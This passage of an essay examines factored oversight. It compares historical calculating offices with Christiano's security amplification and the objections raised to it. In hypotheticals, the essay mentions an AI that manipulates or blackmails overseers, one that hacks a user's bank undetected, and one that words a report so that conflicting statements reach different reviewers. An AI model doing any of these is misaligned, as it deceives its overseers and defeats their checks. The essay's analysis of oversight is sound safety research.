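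So a worker with a black 7 and a black 5 wrote a black 12, a worker with a red 7 and a red 5 wrote a red 12, and a worker with one of each passed them along. Nobody on the addition team had to know what a negative number was. The cleverest feature of the rule may be that workers also knew exactly when to stop. Unskilled workers often try something when they meet an unfamiliar case, but here the sign on the wall required them to give it to somebody else.

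The rule only works if the colours are right. If someone earlier in the process writes a 7 in black when it should be red, and the next worker adds it to a black 5, she will get 12 instead of minus 2. She has followed the instructions perfectly and has no way to know anything is wrong. A second worker given the same sheet would also get 12.

A mathematician can catch an error like that in the finished table, without redoing the sums, by running Prony's method backwards. With one mistake, the table of squares might read 1, 4, 9, 17, 25, 36, 49. The differences are 3, 5, 8, 8, 11 and 13, and the second differences are 2, 3, 0, 3 and 2, when they should all be 2. The three wrong values are centred on the 17, and their pattern (one too many, two too few, one too many) shows that the 17 is too big by one. An unskilled worker could do these subtractions, but somebody has to know that the second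 differences of squares are constant. A smooth error that runs through the whole table would also leave no such pattern.

In its ten years the Project completed 28 volumes of tables and calculations. This is good evidence that people who knew almost nothing about the mathematics could do a great deal of useful mathematical work by following a plan made by people who understood it. During the war the Project also did calculations for the atomic bomb, and NIST notes that the participants did not know what they were computing.

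### Telling the workers what the numbers meant

The strongest claim for telling operators what their calculations are for comes from Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed and where security policy was to keep them from knowing. The physicist Richard Feynman took charge of the laboratory's IBM punched-card machines in January 1945. The operators were mostly young soldiers whom the army had picked for their technical ability, and nobody had told them what they were working on. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a memoir published in 1976, Feynman recalled that they had finished only three problems in nine months, but finished nine in the three months after he got permission and explained the project to them.

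Feynman wrote that all he had to do to bring about a "complete transformation" was tell the men what the work was. They invented better procedures and worked at night without supervision.

Historians of the laboratory agree that output rose sharply, but their figures show a smaller rise than Feynman's. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) reports that the group finished eight problems by the end of 1944, not the three Feynman reported. The machines had arrived in April, so that is nearly one a month. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) reports that the group finished twelve between April and July 1945, or three a month. By those figures the group became a little more than three times as fast, compared with nine times by Feynman's.

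The group had also started using faster multiplying machines in November 1944. According to Feynman, its previous supervisor, Stanley Frankel, had stopped supervising and spent his time making a machine print tables that nobody needed. So part of the improvement may have come simply from having a manager who paid attention. Feynman was that manager, and the account of the improvement is his own.

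Archer attributes a major part of the speedup to running two or three problems at once, with cards of a different colour for each. A problem consisted of a pack of cards that went round the room from machine to machine, and most of the machines had stood idle while they waited for it. This doesn't necessarily count against Feynman, because Lewis says the operators came up with the idea after they had learned what the work was for. The explanation may have caused the improvement by giving them a reason to look for it. But no one tried coloured cards with a group that didn't know the purpose of the work, so it is impossible to say how much the explanation added.

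Another group at Los Alamos, about twenty-five human computers, worked with desk calculators upstairs from the punched-card machines. Many were women with degrees in mathematics or science, but Lewis notes that nobody explained the work to them. They split each problem into parts, which made the work faster and reduced mistakes. They ran the more important calculations twice, and a supervisor, often the mathematician Mary Frankel, checked the results at intermediate points.

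In March 1944, before the IBM machines arrived, this group tested the procedure the machines would use. One woman only multiplied, another only added, and another only cubed, and they passed the numbers along on index cards. Feynman said this was far faster than having each person do every step, and that it matched the speed predicted for the machines. In a later race against the real machines, the women kept up for about two days, until they got tired.

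So people who didn't know the purpose could carry out a fixed procedure as quickly as needed. After Feynman's talk, his operators changed the procedure. His best example comes from the last weeks before the first bomb test, when they had to finish one problem in about a month. A wrong number on one card affected the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, and their neighbours in the cycle after that. Previously, the operators had gone back and started again from the mistake. Now they made up a small pack of about ten cards from around the error and ran it through correctly, while the full pack of fifty kept running with the error still spreading. The small pack went round faster, and when it caught up they used it to replace the damaged cards.

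To do this they had to know which parts of the calculation depended on which, and so how far an error could spread in a given number of cycles. That is different from knowing that the numbers were for a bomb. Feynman had told them both kinds of thing at once, including that a higher pressure meant a bigger release of energy, so we can't use his story to separate the effects of motivation and understanding.

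Feynman tells another story in which understanding clearly mattered. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was separating uranium for the bomb, and the army had told the staff very little about it to preserve secrecy. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited and found people planning to handle purified uranium in water as casually as the ordinary kind. They didn't know that water makes a dangerous chain reaction far easier to start. Segrè noticed large stacks of boxes in one room, and Feynman, who visited after him, found more boxes on the other side of the same wall. Someone responsible for one room could have counted its boxes correctly and never learned that the total was unsafe.

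The army wanted Feynman to give the plant a list of rules without the physics. He replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood how the material worked. A colonel then let him explain the physics, and the staff learned to do the safety calculations themselves and began to redesign the plant.

### Who did the checking

These offices are good evidence that people can do accurate routine arithmetic without understanding the whole calculation, as Prony's clerks, Blanch's addition team and the women with the index cards did. But their work was always checked. Some checks involved doing the work twice, and others relied on people like Prony's skilled calculators, Blanch and Mary Frankel, who knew what the numbers should look like. Even deciding which errors to ignore required someone with that knowledge. At Los Alamos, the planners designed the procedure so that small errors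 would do little harm, and the operators corrected only the important digits.

None of these offices had to deal with anyone who deliberately supplied false numbers. A computer who copied from a colleague was dishonest, but he was trying to save himself work and would have been happy for the figures to be right. The secrecy at Los Alamos was meant to stop information getting out through the workers, not to stop anyone misleading them.

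Prony's checks would have been little use against deliberate deception, because the same skilled calculators gave both workshops their starting numbers and worked out the pivots. Suppose a dishonest calculator in charge of the table of squares had given both workshops 1, 3 and 4 to start from instead of 1, 3 and 2. Both would have written 1, 4, 11, 22, 37. The clerks would have made no mistakes, the two copies would have agreed, and the last number would have matched the pivot the calculator had prepared for it. But anyone who knew that the table was supposed to contain squares would have noticed that 11 is not a square.

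## The argument that a small view protects an overseer

The calculating offices never had to plan for somebody who might want to mislead their workers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano started from that possibility. He argued that a large group of overseers who each see very little could be harder to deceive than any one of them, and called the problem of building such a group *security amplification*.

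Christiano uses *attack* to mean a sequence of messages that makes an honest overseer stop cooperating. An overseer cooperates by telling the truth, volunteering useful information and following instructions. He calls such an overseer "corrigible". William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) gives blackmail and misleading philosophical arguments as possible examples of attacks. The first overseer to give in can pass the attack on to the others.

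Christiano wanted secure groups for iterated amplification, a training method in which an overseer works on a hard problem with many copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to match what the group achieved, and the overseer repeats the process with copies of the new one.

Adding more copies helps with some failures. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the example of an agent that answers correctly 80 percent of the time. If eleven such agents err independently, a majority will be correct about 99 percent of the time. But an argument that corrupts one copy will corrupt all eleven, much as Babbage's independent computers all repeated the errors in a table they shared. Christiano therefore looked for a way to stop any copy from reading the whole argument.

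### Four premises

His reasoning depends on four claims:

1. A group can break any question above some basic level of complexity into strictly simpler questions.
2. The simplest attack on an individual has some minimum complexity.
3. The basic questions, which nobody breaks down further, are all simpler than that attack.
4. A group of cooperative individuals stays cooperative.

If all four are true, a message that would corrupt any member who read it all can be sent to the group safely, because no member will read enough of it to be in danger. The simplest attack that works on the group is then more complex than the simplest one that works on a person. Christiano hoped to repeat the step, building groups out of groups, until any successful attack would be too complex for anyone to construct.

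But somebody has to split the original question, and it seems this person would have to read it first. Christiano's answer is a procedure he calls meta-execution, in which workers handle messages they haven't opened. A worker might receive the instruction "Find out whether the claim in message 1 follows from the evidence in message 2", without the text of either. She can ask one colleague for the first half of message 1 and another for the subject of message 2, and pass their answers along unread. Only the workers at the lowest level of delegation see any of the original text, and each sees only a few words.

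### What makes a question simple

Length is a poor measure of complexity, because a short question can be very strange and a long one routine. Christiano measured how unlikely a question is. He imagined picking questions at random by a mixture of harmless methods, such as typing random characters, asking about events in his own life, or flipping coins to work down through a hierarchy of topics. Half the time, he would pick a random question and then take one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is

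k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in about a million has 20. The complexity of the simplest attack therefore indicates roughly how many random questions an overseer could answer before encountering an attack.

The measure also shows when a subquestion is simpler than the question it came from. Suppose Q has 16 subquestions and Q′ is one of them. The process can reach Q′ by choosing the subquestion method (probability 1/2), drawing Q (probability µ(Q)) and picking Q′ from the sixteen (probability 1/16). So Q contributes µ(Q)/32 to the probability of Q′. If no other route led to Q′, it would be 5 bits more complex than Q, because 32 = 2⁵. If 32 questions as likely as Q each led to Q′ in this way, their contributions would add up to µ(Q), and Q′ would be no more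 complex than Q. With more than 32, it would be simpler.

Splitting therefore works when many different questions share the same subquestions. Christiano's example is "When did this happen?", which can be a subquestion of both "Did this event cause the Great Depression?" and "Did it result from the Spanish flu?" With 16 subquestions, each must omit about 5 bits of information about the original question.

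That loss makes the subquestion safer, but the person answering it also knows less about why it matters, like the waterworks reviewer who read only about the summer tests.

Christiano was sure that he had not found the right definition and expected that others could improve on it. He thought a good one would need a network of questions in which any small set of subquestions leads back to a much larger set of parent questions. He gave no proof that hard questions can be divided in this way at every level.

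### Ten words or a weather map

Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ (a hundred million) random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer. He felt "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

These are guesses, but people could test the lower one. Christiano estimated that one person writing a question every thirty seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people would produce 2 million. He suspected that people trying to write attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people choosing questions at random. The ten people's 2 million attempts would then be worth between 20 million and 2 billion random questions, a range that includes the lower guess of 10⁸. Even at the fastest of these rates, they would need 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover the higher guess of 10³⁰.

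Saunders uses the term *low-bandwidth overseer* for an overseer who may see only inputs from a set small enough to test. The restriction covers both the question and any answers that come back from subquestions. He calculated that a set of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ possible inputs allows 6 to 24 pixels of a picture with sixteen shades of grey, 5 to 20 letters in any order, or 2 to 7 words in any order from a vocabulary of 10,000. Ordinary English is more predictable than random words, so the same limits allow about 10 to 38 words.

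The clerks in the weather office saw far more than that. Abercromby mentioned 75 stations. If each could report 26 different pressures, from 28.5 to 31.0 inches in steps of a tenth, there were 26⁷⁵, or about 10¹⁰⁶, possible pressure charts. A clerk limited to 10⁸ possibilities could have seen the readings of five stations, and one limited to 10³⁰ could have seen twenty-one.

Raw size is a rough stand-in for Christiano's measure, which depends on how likely a question is. Neighbouring stations usually report similar pressures, so most of those 10¹⁰⁶ charts would never occur. A chart with 30.0 inches at every station has as many figures as any other, but someone could easily think of it at random. If each reading added only one bit that the clerk could not have guessed from neighbouring readings, the chart would carry 75 bits, which is below the upper threshold but almost three times the lower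 one. So even a Signal Corps clerk, whose task was narrow by ordinary standards, had a wide view by Christiano's measure.

The waterworks reviewers have a much wider view still. Five pages might hold 2,000 words, more than fifty times the 38 words that correspond to 10³⁰. To meet the lower limit, the town would have to cut its report into about 8,000 pieces of ten words each and then find a way to combine the 8,000 judgments into one.

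### Does a time limit protect anyone?

Saunders contrasts this with a *high-bandwidth overseer*, who has between fifteen minutes and a day. This overseer can read as much of the input as time allows, including the results of any subtasks, and mainly has to try to be helpful. Most people can read three or four thousand words in fifteen minutes, about a hundred times what the upper threshold permits.

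A time limit, like a short fragment, might still help against slow persuasion. Each overseer also starts fresh, so a corrupted one has to do damage or pass the attack on before its time runs out. But a time limit doesn't protect against a bad argument that takes two minutes to read, and it leaves the overseer less time to find the flaw. A reviewer who suspects a mistake in a statistical test can redo the test if she has a day, but with only fifteen minutes she may have to accept it or object on instinct.

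Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that even a day's limit would protect people. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), he imagined training a very intelligent system to win the approval of people with an IQ of 90 who each work for one day. He expected the system to manipulate them, because they "are not secure systems". He also gave a different reason for the limit, which was to save labour. As he understood the plan, developers could not collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month.

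High-bandwidth oversight lets people use their common sense, and developers could try some version of it now. But Saunders warned that it becomes less secure as it grows, because each extra copy gives an attack another chance to succeed. If each copy independently had one chance in a million of going wrong, a group of a million would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one that did.

He also warned against combining the arguments for the two schemes. Someone might find the fifteen-minute version plausible and then count Christiano's confidence in its favour, although Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version more likely to work. The computer scientist Wei Dai thought this confusion arose partly because Christiano had first described overseers who worked for a whole day. When Christiano introduced security amplification in October 2016, some readers kept the intuitions they had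 formed about the older plan. Anyone who cites security amplification in defence of a five-page review makes the same mistake.

Readers of Saunders's post discussed a hybrid in which a high-bandwidth group would design the low-bandwidth overseers. One objection was that a corrupted group could hide an attack in its design and so corrupt the people who checked it. The reply was that a group of 10¹⁵ copies might do the job safely even if a group of 10²⁰ would probably go wrong.

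### An overseer made of answers

Saunders points out that if an overseer sees only 10⁸ different inputs, developers could record what the person does with each one and use the resulting table instead of the person. At thirty seconds per entry, the recording would take about 400 people one year. So anyone who doubts that a great many lookups in a fixed table could judge a safety report should have the same doubt about low-bandwidth overseers.

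Christiano accepted the comparison and saw an opportunity in it. If enough copies of such a limited overseer could together reason as well as anyone might want, a property he called universality, then all that reasoning could be built from the table, a small core that researchers could study and perhaps verify. But he left open whether the limited overseers would be universal or would get stuck.

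Blanch's sign about red and black numbers was in effect a lookup table with three entries, but it worked only because she had already planned the calculation around it. Low-bandwidth oversight would require a similar plan for every kind of judgment the overseers had to make, including judgments about philosophy and about what people want. Saunders said working through these requirements had made him more nervous about Christiano's approach. High-bandwidth overseers could handle at least some of the hard questions as they came up.

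Dai asked why developers would need people at all if they only acted as "human transistors" carrying out a procedure. Christiano gave two reasons. First, a procedure might be correct but far too slow to use, and training a model to imitate its results could make it practical. Second, people answering even very small questions can express much more than a hand-written program. He thought that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50 percent chance it would use a core people understood, and the same chance it would use a messy one learned from human behaviour.

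### Skills that don't come apart

Some abilities seem to work only on a whole task. A fluent translator can translate a French sentence into English without being able to explain fully how. If she sees only two words at a time, she can't use most of what she knows.

Christiano, who credited the example to Dai, proposed to keep splitting the task anyway. He accepted that the translations would get worse, and that after enough rounds the group might know no French and be able to do no more than recommend a dictionary. He argued that this could be acceptable if the group learned to use outside help, including human translators. But outside help can also contain attacks, so the group would have to weigh its value against the risk.

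Dai asked for an example of how the splitting would work and chose an ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano suggested trying every way of dividing the sentence in two, asking for the likely meanings of each half, and then asking which pairs of meanings make sense together. He thought a simple approach like this would probably work, but said the group would have to go "a lot deeper" to find the less obvious meaning.

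Dai (2018) argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that people may be no better at explaining how they cooperate than how they translate. To be helpful, a person has to work out what a request means, what the user cares about, and how to leave the user in control. If this task is split into small enough pieces, the overseers might take everything literally and have no common sense. They could try to learn common sense from other people, but this brings back the original difficulty, because large lessons could include an attack and small ones could leave out what the overseers need to know.

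Dai gave the example of a user who asks an AI to make some money. The AI doesn't know that the user would consider hacking wrong, so it hacks into the user's bank without being detected. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence. The AI would have stopped cooperating only if it had concealed the hack to prevent the user from correcting it. He thought a competent system would probably avoid the mistake.

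The distinction is important for Christiano's project, which aims to build AI systems that try to help. It is less reassuring about an overseer, because a reviewer who approves a dangerous chlorine program after taking a question too literally has still approved it. A reply under Dai's post says that overseers with more information may be competent but insecure, while those with very little may be secure but incompetent. The writer wasn't sure whether any amount in between would make them both competent and secure enough.

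### Harmless steps in a harmful procedure

The way the group divides its work can be faulty even if no overseer ever encounters an attack. In an example from Christiano, a group decides what to do for a user by first asking "What does the user want?" and then asking what behaviour would be best according to the answer. Both questions look harmless, but the first answer is only an approximation, and in answering the second question, the group pursues it as if it were exact. If the user tried to correct the approximation, the group might treat the correction as an obstacle.

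He later suggested asking what to do given a *best guess* about the user's values, so that the group has a reason to check. Similarly, a group deciding how to make toast should ask about advantages and disadvantages together, and never only for the fastest way, since that might burn down the kitchen.

Dai had misunderstood the original example because he assumed that any sensible description of someone's values would include the uncertainty about them. He guessed that more than 80 percent of readers had been confused too, and Christiano admitted that he had been "sloppy". Two people who had thought hard about the method had understood a two-step split differently, even though nobody had attacked either of them.

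Dai also compared splitting a task to programming, where a mistake in the instructions can do damage even if the machine follows them perfectly. Giving an overseer a small view doesn't remove that kind of mistake. Christiano acknowledged a related limit, which is that security amplification removes weaknesses that come from the human overseer, but training a model to imitate the group can introduce new ones.

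Zhu's FAQ gives an example of goals that change as they pass through a group. The operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and each set of agents does what it was asked. One set decides that more views would help, and another, which doesn't know why anyone wants more views, counts every view three times.

Yudkowsky made the general objection by reversing John Searle's "Chinese room". In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows only English follows rules for handling pieces of paper, and the room as a whole gives sensible answers in Chinese. Searle used it to argue that such a system does not understand Chinese. Yudkowsky argued that, if the room does understand, the man inside still can't influence what it says, even to order the food he likes. In the same way, good people could carry out the steps of a harmful calculation without their goodness affecting the result. Letting them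 break the rules when they saw fit wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to do it.

The workers of the Mathematical Tables Project didn't know that some of their sums were for the atomic bomb, so they had no opportunity to object to it. Checking each other's sums would not have given them that opportunity.

Christiano agreed that cooperative agents can carry out a process that works against the user, but argued that this happens only when something in the system pushes towards a bad result. A designer could therefore try to build a more capable group without adding any such pressure. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can divide up thinking, and hoped to settle it by experiment. Yudkowsky asked how agents who know only arithmetic, and who each have a day to learn some algebra, could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He could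 not see how they would do it except by running a program that none of them understood.

Christiano's reply gives a direction for research, but it doesn't show that a cooperative group stays cooperative. In a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he wrote that if corrigibility is a useful concept, it "has definitely not been pinned down yet", and that nobody had a training method they believed would ensure it. According to Zhu's FAQ, how to make a group more capable while keeping it on the user's side is also an open problem.

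### Christiano's later view

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano was still relatively optimistic about iterated amplification, though he said his view could change depending on whether AI systems became deceptive and how they responded to simple oversight. He seems to have been less certain that overseers should see very little. Dai recalled in a later discussion that Christiano was about evenly divided between low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth oversight when he last talked about the choice.

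Around 2023, Christiano told Dai that without major conceptual progress, iterated amplification was unlikely to keep working as AI systems became ever more capable. He thought the same of debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. But he saw little sign that this was yet a practical problem for systems only modestly more capable than people. He also said that methods based on dividing tasks were by then a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the leading labs.

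## Where fragments fail: parts that depend on one another

Suppose four weather stations in a line from west to east report pressures of 30.0, 29.7, 29.4 and 29.7 inches. None of these readings is remarkable, so a clerk who saw only one would have no reason to suspect a storm. But the pressure falls as far as the third station and then rises again, so there is a centre of low pressure near that station. A clerk who saw only the second and third readings couldn't tell whether the pressure kept falling further east. Finding the low takes readings from the third station and both its neighbours, which the indications officer had because his chart showed the whole line.

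Some tasks on the same four numbers don't have this difficulty. Four people who each know one reading can easily find the highest or the total. The difficulty depends on how much information has to pass between the fragments, which computer scientists have studied closely because they often split one calculation among thousands of machines.

### Short messages and long ones

To find the highest pressure among 75 stations, five clerks can take fifteen stations each and report the highest pressure they find. The aggregator then picks the highest of the five. Totals, counts and minimums can be split up the same way. *Data Cube*, a 1990s paper by Gray and colleagues on summarizing databases, calls such functions "distributive".

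An average needs a slightly longer message. If five stations average 30.0 inches and fifteen others average 29.6, those two figures average 29.8, but all twenty stations average 29.7. Each clerk therefore has to send a total and a count. Gray and colleagues call a function "algebraic" if a message of fixed length is enough, however many items the fragment contains.

The median, or middle value, of a data set can't always be found from a short summary of each fragment. Suppose three clerks hold the numbers 1, 2, 9; 3, 4, 10; and 5, 6, 11. Their medians are 2, 4 and 6, and the median of those is 4, but the median of all nine numbers is 5. As the fragments grow, the clerks may have to send more of their data to find the overall median.

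Correcting the data can also make a task harder. If a sixteenth station reports to one of the five clerks, he can update the highest pressure at once. But if the highest reading turns out to be a mistake, someone has to go back to the readings of the clerk who sent it, because he never sent the aggregator his second-highest. An aggregator who keeps only the reviewers' verdicts on a safety report would have the same trouble if a test had to be withdrawn.

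Finding a contradiction is harder still, because it may lie between any two items. *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Cost of a Map-Reduce Computation* (Afrati, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2012) describes a task as a set of results, each of which depends on certain inputs. If the workers have only one round, every result needs at least one worker who holds all of its inputs, so someone must have both pages to find a contradiction between them.

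Ullman (2012), in *Designing Good MapReduce Algorithms*, describes a Stanford student team that ran into this requirement. The students had medical records for about a million patients and wanted to find unknown interactions among 6,500 drugs. Neither drug's record shows an interaction by itself, so they had to compare the records for every pair. They planned to use a separate worker for each of the 21 million pairs, which meant copying each drug's record 6,499 times. Ullman puts the traffic at about 20 terabytes, although copying one-megabyte records that many times would come to 42 terabytes. The job was too big to run, even with free computing time from Amazon.

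The team then sorted the drugs into 65 groups of 100 and gave each worker two groups. That took 2,080 workers with 200 records each and cut the traffic by a factor of about a hundred. The job finished and turned up several suspicious combinations that nobody had known about. In Ullman's general formula for this scheme, halving the number of records a worker can hold doubles the number of copies of each record and quadruples the number of workers.

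### How many views it takes

A simple count gives the smallest number of workers that could possibly be enough. Write C(n, t) for the number of ways to choose t items from n. If a fault involves t items, and could involve any t of them, there are C(n, t) groups to check. A worker with a view of k items sees C(k, t) of those groups. So the number of views must be at least

C(n, t) / C(k, t)

For 75 items and views of 15, this gives the following figures.

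| Items that must be seen together | Groups among 75 items | Groups in one view of 15 | Views needed, by the simple count | Views needed, by a sharper count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2,775 | 105 | 27 | 30 |
| 3 | 67,525 | 455 | 149 | 160 |

The sharper figures come from a formula in *New constructions for covering designs* (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995). To cover every pair, each station must appear with all 74 others. It can appear with at most fourteen of them in any one view, so it must be in at least six views. Seventy-five stations with six appearances each fill 450 places, which requires at least thirty views of fifteen places each. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) gives the proof for groups of any size, which repeats the same step once for each extra item in the group.

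Thirty views are also enough for pairs. We can sort the 75 stations into 25 packets of three and lay the packets out in a five-by-five square. Five clerks each take a row, five each take a column, and twenty each take a diagonal that wraps round at the edges, moving one, two, three or four columns for each row. Each clerk has fifteen stations, and any two packets share exactly one row, column or diagonal. For triples, a general result that Gordon and colleagues quote guarantees that 1,056 views would be enough, so the minimum is somewhere between 160 and 1,056.

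The forty waterworks reviewers are far too few to compare every page with every other. A 200-page report has 19,900 pairs of pages, and forty people with five pages each see 400 of them, or about 2 percent. By the sharper formula, it would take at least 2,000 five-page reviewers to put every pair in front of at least one reviewer, and at least 131,360 to do so for every set of three pages. Low-bandwidth oversight would need the report cut into 8,000 ten-word pieces, and comparing each piece with every other would take 32 million readings of twenty words.

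Wider views require much less reading in total. If the town cut the report into quarters and gave each reviewer two of them, six people could cover every pair of pages. Together they would read 600 pages, while the five-page reviewers would read at least 10,000. But each of the six would have read half the report, so it would be hard to claim that a narrow view protected them.

### Knowing which parts could conflict

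These counts assume that any pair might matter. If somebody knows in advance which pairs could, the cost can fall enormously.

Afrati and colleagues' most exact result is about strings of 0s and 1s. Suppose workers who can each hold 1,024 strings must find all the pairs of twenty-digit strings that differ in exactly one digit. There are about a million twenty-digit strings, so comparing every string with every other would mean sending each one to at least 1,025 workers. But two strings that differ in one digit must agree on either their first ten digits or their last ten. It is therefore enough to send each string to two workers, one who collects all the strings with the same first half and one who collects all those with the same last half. Afrati and colleagues proved that no one-round method can use fewer copies when each worker can hold only 1,024 strings.

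A divided review could sort statements by subject instead of by page, much as the weather office divided its work by measurement instead of by region. One reviewer might get every statement in the waterworks report about the season of the tests, and another every statement about the chlorine sensor. The first would see "all tests took place in summer" beside "the program is safe all year".

But the sorting takes judgment, because whoever does it must recognize that a remark about warm water on page 31 and a promise about January on page 164 concern the same subject. An AI that wanted to hide the conflict could word the two passages so that they went to different reviewers, a risk that doesn't arise when splitting a string of digits.

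### What a summary leaves out

Workers can also avoid seeing every item if they pass on summaries. The counting bound applies only when workers must see the original items together, which isn't always necessary.

Suppose an office has to total a bill of 1,000 lines, each with a price and a quantity. The total depends on all 2,000 numbers, and no clerk can hold that many at once. But twenty clerks can each take fifty lines, multiply each price by its quantity, and pass on a subtotal. The aggregator then adds the twenty subtotals and gets the exact total.

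Afrati and colleagues used this method to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, when the tables are large. Each entry in the result is calculated like such a bill. If both tables have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and each worker can hold 10,000 numbers, passing on subtotals needs a tenth as much traffic as the best method without them. This works because numbers can be added in any order, so a subtotal keeps everything about the fifty lines that affects the final total.

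A summary of the four weather stations' readings may lose the information needed to find a low. If one clerk averages the two western readings and another averages the two eastern ones, they will report 29.85 and 29.55, which looks like a steady fall towards the east. Readings of 30.0, 29.7, 29.7 and 29.4 would give the same averages with no low among the four stations. But if each clerk reports only whether the pressure rises or falls from west to east between their two stations, the aggregator receives "falling" and "rising" and knows there is a low somewhere in the middle. This summary is shorter, and it is more useful because whoever chose it knew what the aggregator was looking for.

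That knowledge is often missing when people summarize a document. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) pointed out that an outline can easily record how the main parts of something relate to each other, and how the details within each part relate. But information about how a detail in one part relates to a detail in another "has no place in the outline and is likely to be lost". A fair summary of the waterworks chapter on dosing might say that the program kept chlorine within 2 percent of its target in every test and leave out the season, which would seem like a minor detail to anyone who hadn't read page 164.

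Longer summaries help only up to a point. Suppose a chapter establishes twenty yes-or-no facts, any of which might matter elsewhere, so there are about a million possible combinations of answers. A summary with room for ten yes-or-no answers has only 1,024 possible versions, so each version must stand for about a thousand different combinations on average. When two chapters with different answers have the same summary, someone who reads only the summary can't tell which answer is right for the facts on which they differ.

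Asking questions is more efficient than guessing which facts to send. The reviewer of page 164 could ask "Did the tests cover winter?" and a one-word answer would expose the problem. This is also the hope behind Christiano's network of small questions. But it only works if the reviewer realizes that the season matters and the people who answer know where to look.

### When sound judgments give inconsistent verdicts

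So far the difficulty has been getting information to the right person. A group can also go wrong when all its members have considered everything and reasoned consistently. *Group knowledge and group rationality* (Christian List, 2005) gives the example of three experts reporting on air pollution in a city. They must decide whether the level of fine particles exceeds 50 micrograms per cubic metre, whether a level that high would significantly raise the risk of lung disease, and whether residents therefore have a raised risk.

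| | Particles exceed the level | That level raises the risk | Residents have a raised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | True | True | True |
| Expert 2 | True | False | False |
| Expert 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Although each expert's three answers are consistent, the majority's answers contradict one another. By two votes to one on each question, the committee finds that there is too much pollution, that this much pollution is harmful, and that nobody is at greater risk from it. Philosophers call this a *discursive dilemma*.

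If each of three judges were equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on the two premises, the votes would conflict in this way in 6 of 64 cases, or about one committee in eleven.

Other voting rules don't remove the problem in general. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that, for questions connected in this sort of way, no rule can always give a complete and consistent set of answers while meeting three conditions:

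- It accepts any combination of views that the members might consistently hold.
- It gives every member's views equal weight.
- It decides each question only from the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

A group has to give up at least one of these conditions or leave some questions undecided. Groups usually choose to treat the questions differently. If the experts vote on the two premises and derive the conclusion, the group concludes that the city has a health problem, but if they vote only on the conclusion, it concludes that the city does not. Each expert's opinion is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the procedure.

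List warns that people can exploit this by choosing the premises strategically. If the committee treated the level of pollution and the risk to residents as its premises, it would have to conclude that such a level is harmless. An AI that prepared its reviewers' questions might therefore affect the verdict without misleading any reviewer on any question.

List and Pettit's theorem doesn't apply to factored oversight, which gives up the second and third conditions. Each overseer judges only some of the questions, and the aggregator works out the conclusion from their answers. The result will be consistent, but it may depend on who judged what. Suppose one expert decides the question about the particle level, another decides whether that level is harmful, and the conclusion holds only if both say yes. Of the six ways to assign two of the three experts to the two questions, three make the conclusion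 true and three make it false.

### When each person judges one premise

List also asked when dividing the premises among specialists makes a group more accurate. In his model, a conclusion is true only if every premise is true. Each person has the same chance of being right about any premise, and their mistakes are independent.

The case for splitting up the question is strong in this model. Suppose there are two premises and each person judges each one correctly 60 percent of the time. Somebody who judges both will recognize a true conclusion only 36 percent of the time. If fifty people vote on the conclusion directly, the majority will nearly always reject it when it is true, and adding people makes rejection more likely. If they vote on each premise and derive the conclusion from the results, the majority will be right about each premise a little over 92 percent of the time, and about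 both roughly 85 percent.

When a separate group of twenty-five judges each premise, people may become better at judging the one they study, but there are fewer votes to cancel out individual mistakes. If specializing doesn't raise each person's accuracy above 60 percent, each group is right about 85 percent of the time, and the chance that both are right falls to 72 percent. To make up for the smaller groups, each person's accuracy must rise to about 64 percent with two premises, 67 percent with three, and 69 percent with four.

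List calls the required improvement strikingly small, which is fair for people who start near 50 percent accuracy. It is larger for people who start at 75 percent, who need about 83 percent with two premises and 91 percent with four. Reaching 91 percent means eliminating almost two-thirds of their mistakes. But missing that target would hardly matter in practice, because even twenty-five unspecialized people with 75 percent accuracy produce a correct majority 99.7 percent of the time.

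For factored oversight, it matters more whether people become more accurate when they judge only one part. List has in mind specialists with more time for a narrower subject. But a reviewer who sees only one part also has less information, which might make them less accurate. If their accuracy fell from 60 to 55 percent, the two groups of twenty-five would both be right only about 48 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the undivided group. If lacking that information misled them all in the same way, extra votes would help little.

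The model also assumes that somebody has listed all the premises. The waterworks conclusion depends on three: the tests were accurate, the calculations were right, and the tests covered the conditions in which the program will run. No specialist will judge the third premise if no one writes it down.

### Strong links and weak links

Simon described a condition under which treating the parts separately does little harm. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outside walls and well-insulated walls between rooms. Thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In his example, heat flows between neighbouring cubicles at a rate of 100 if they share a room, and 1 or 2 if a room wall separates them.

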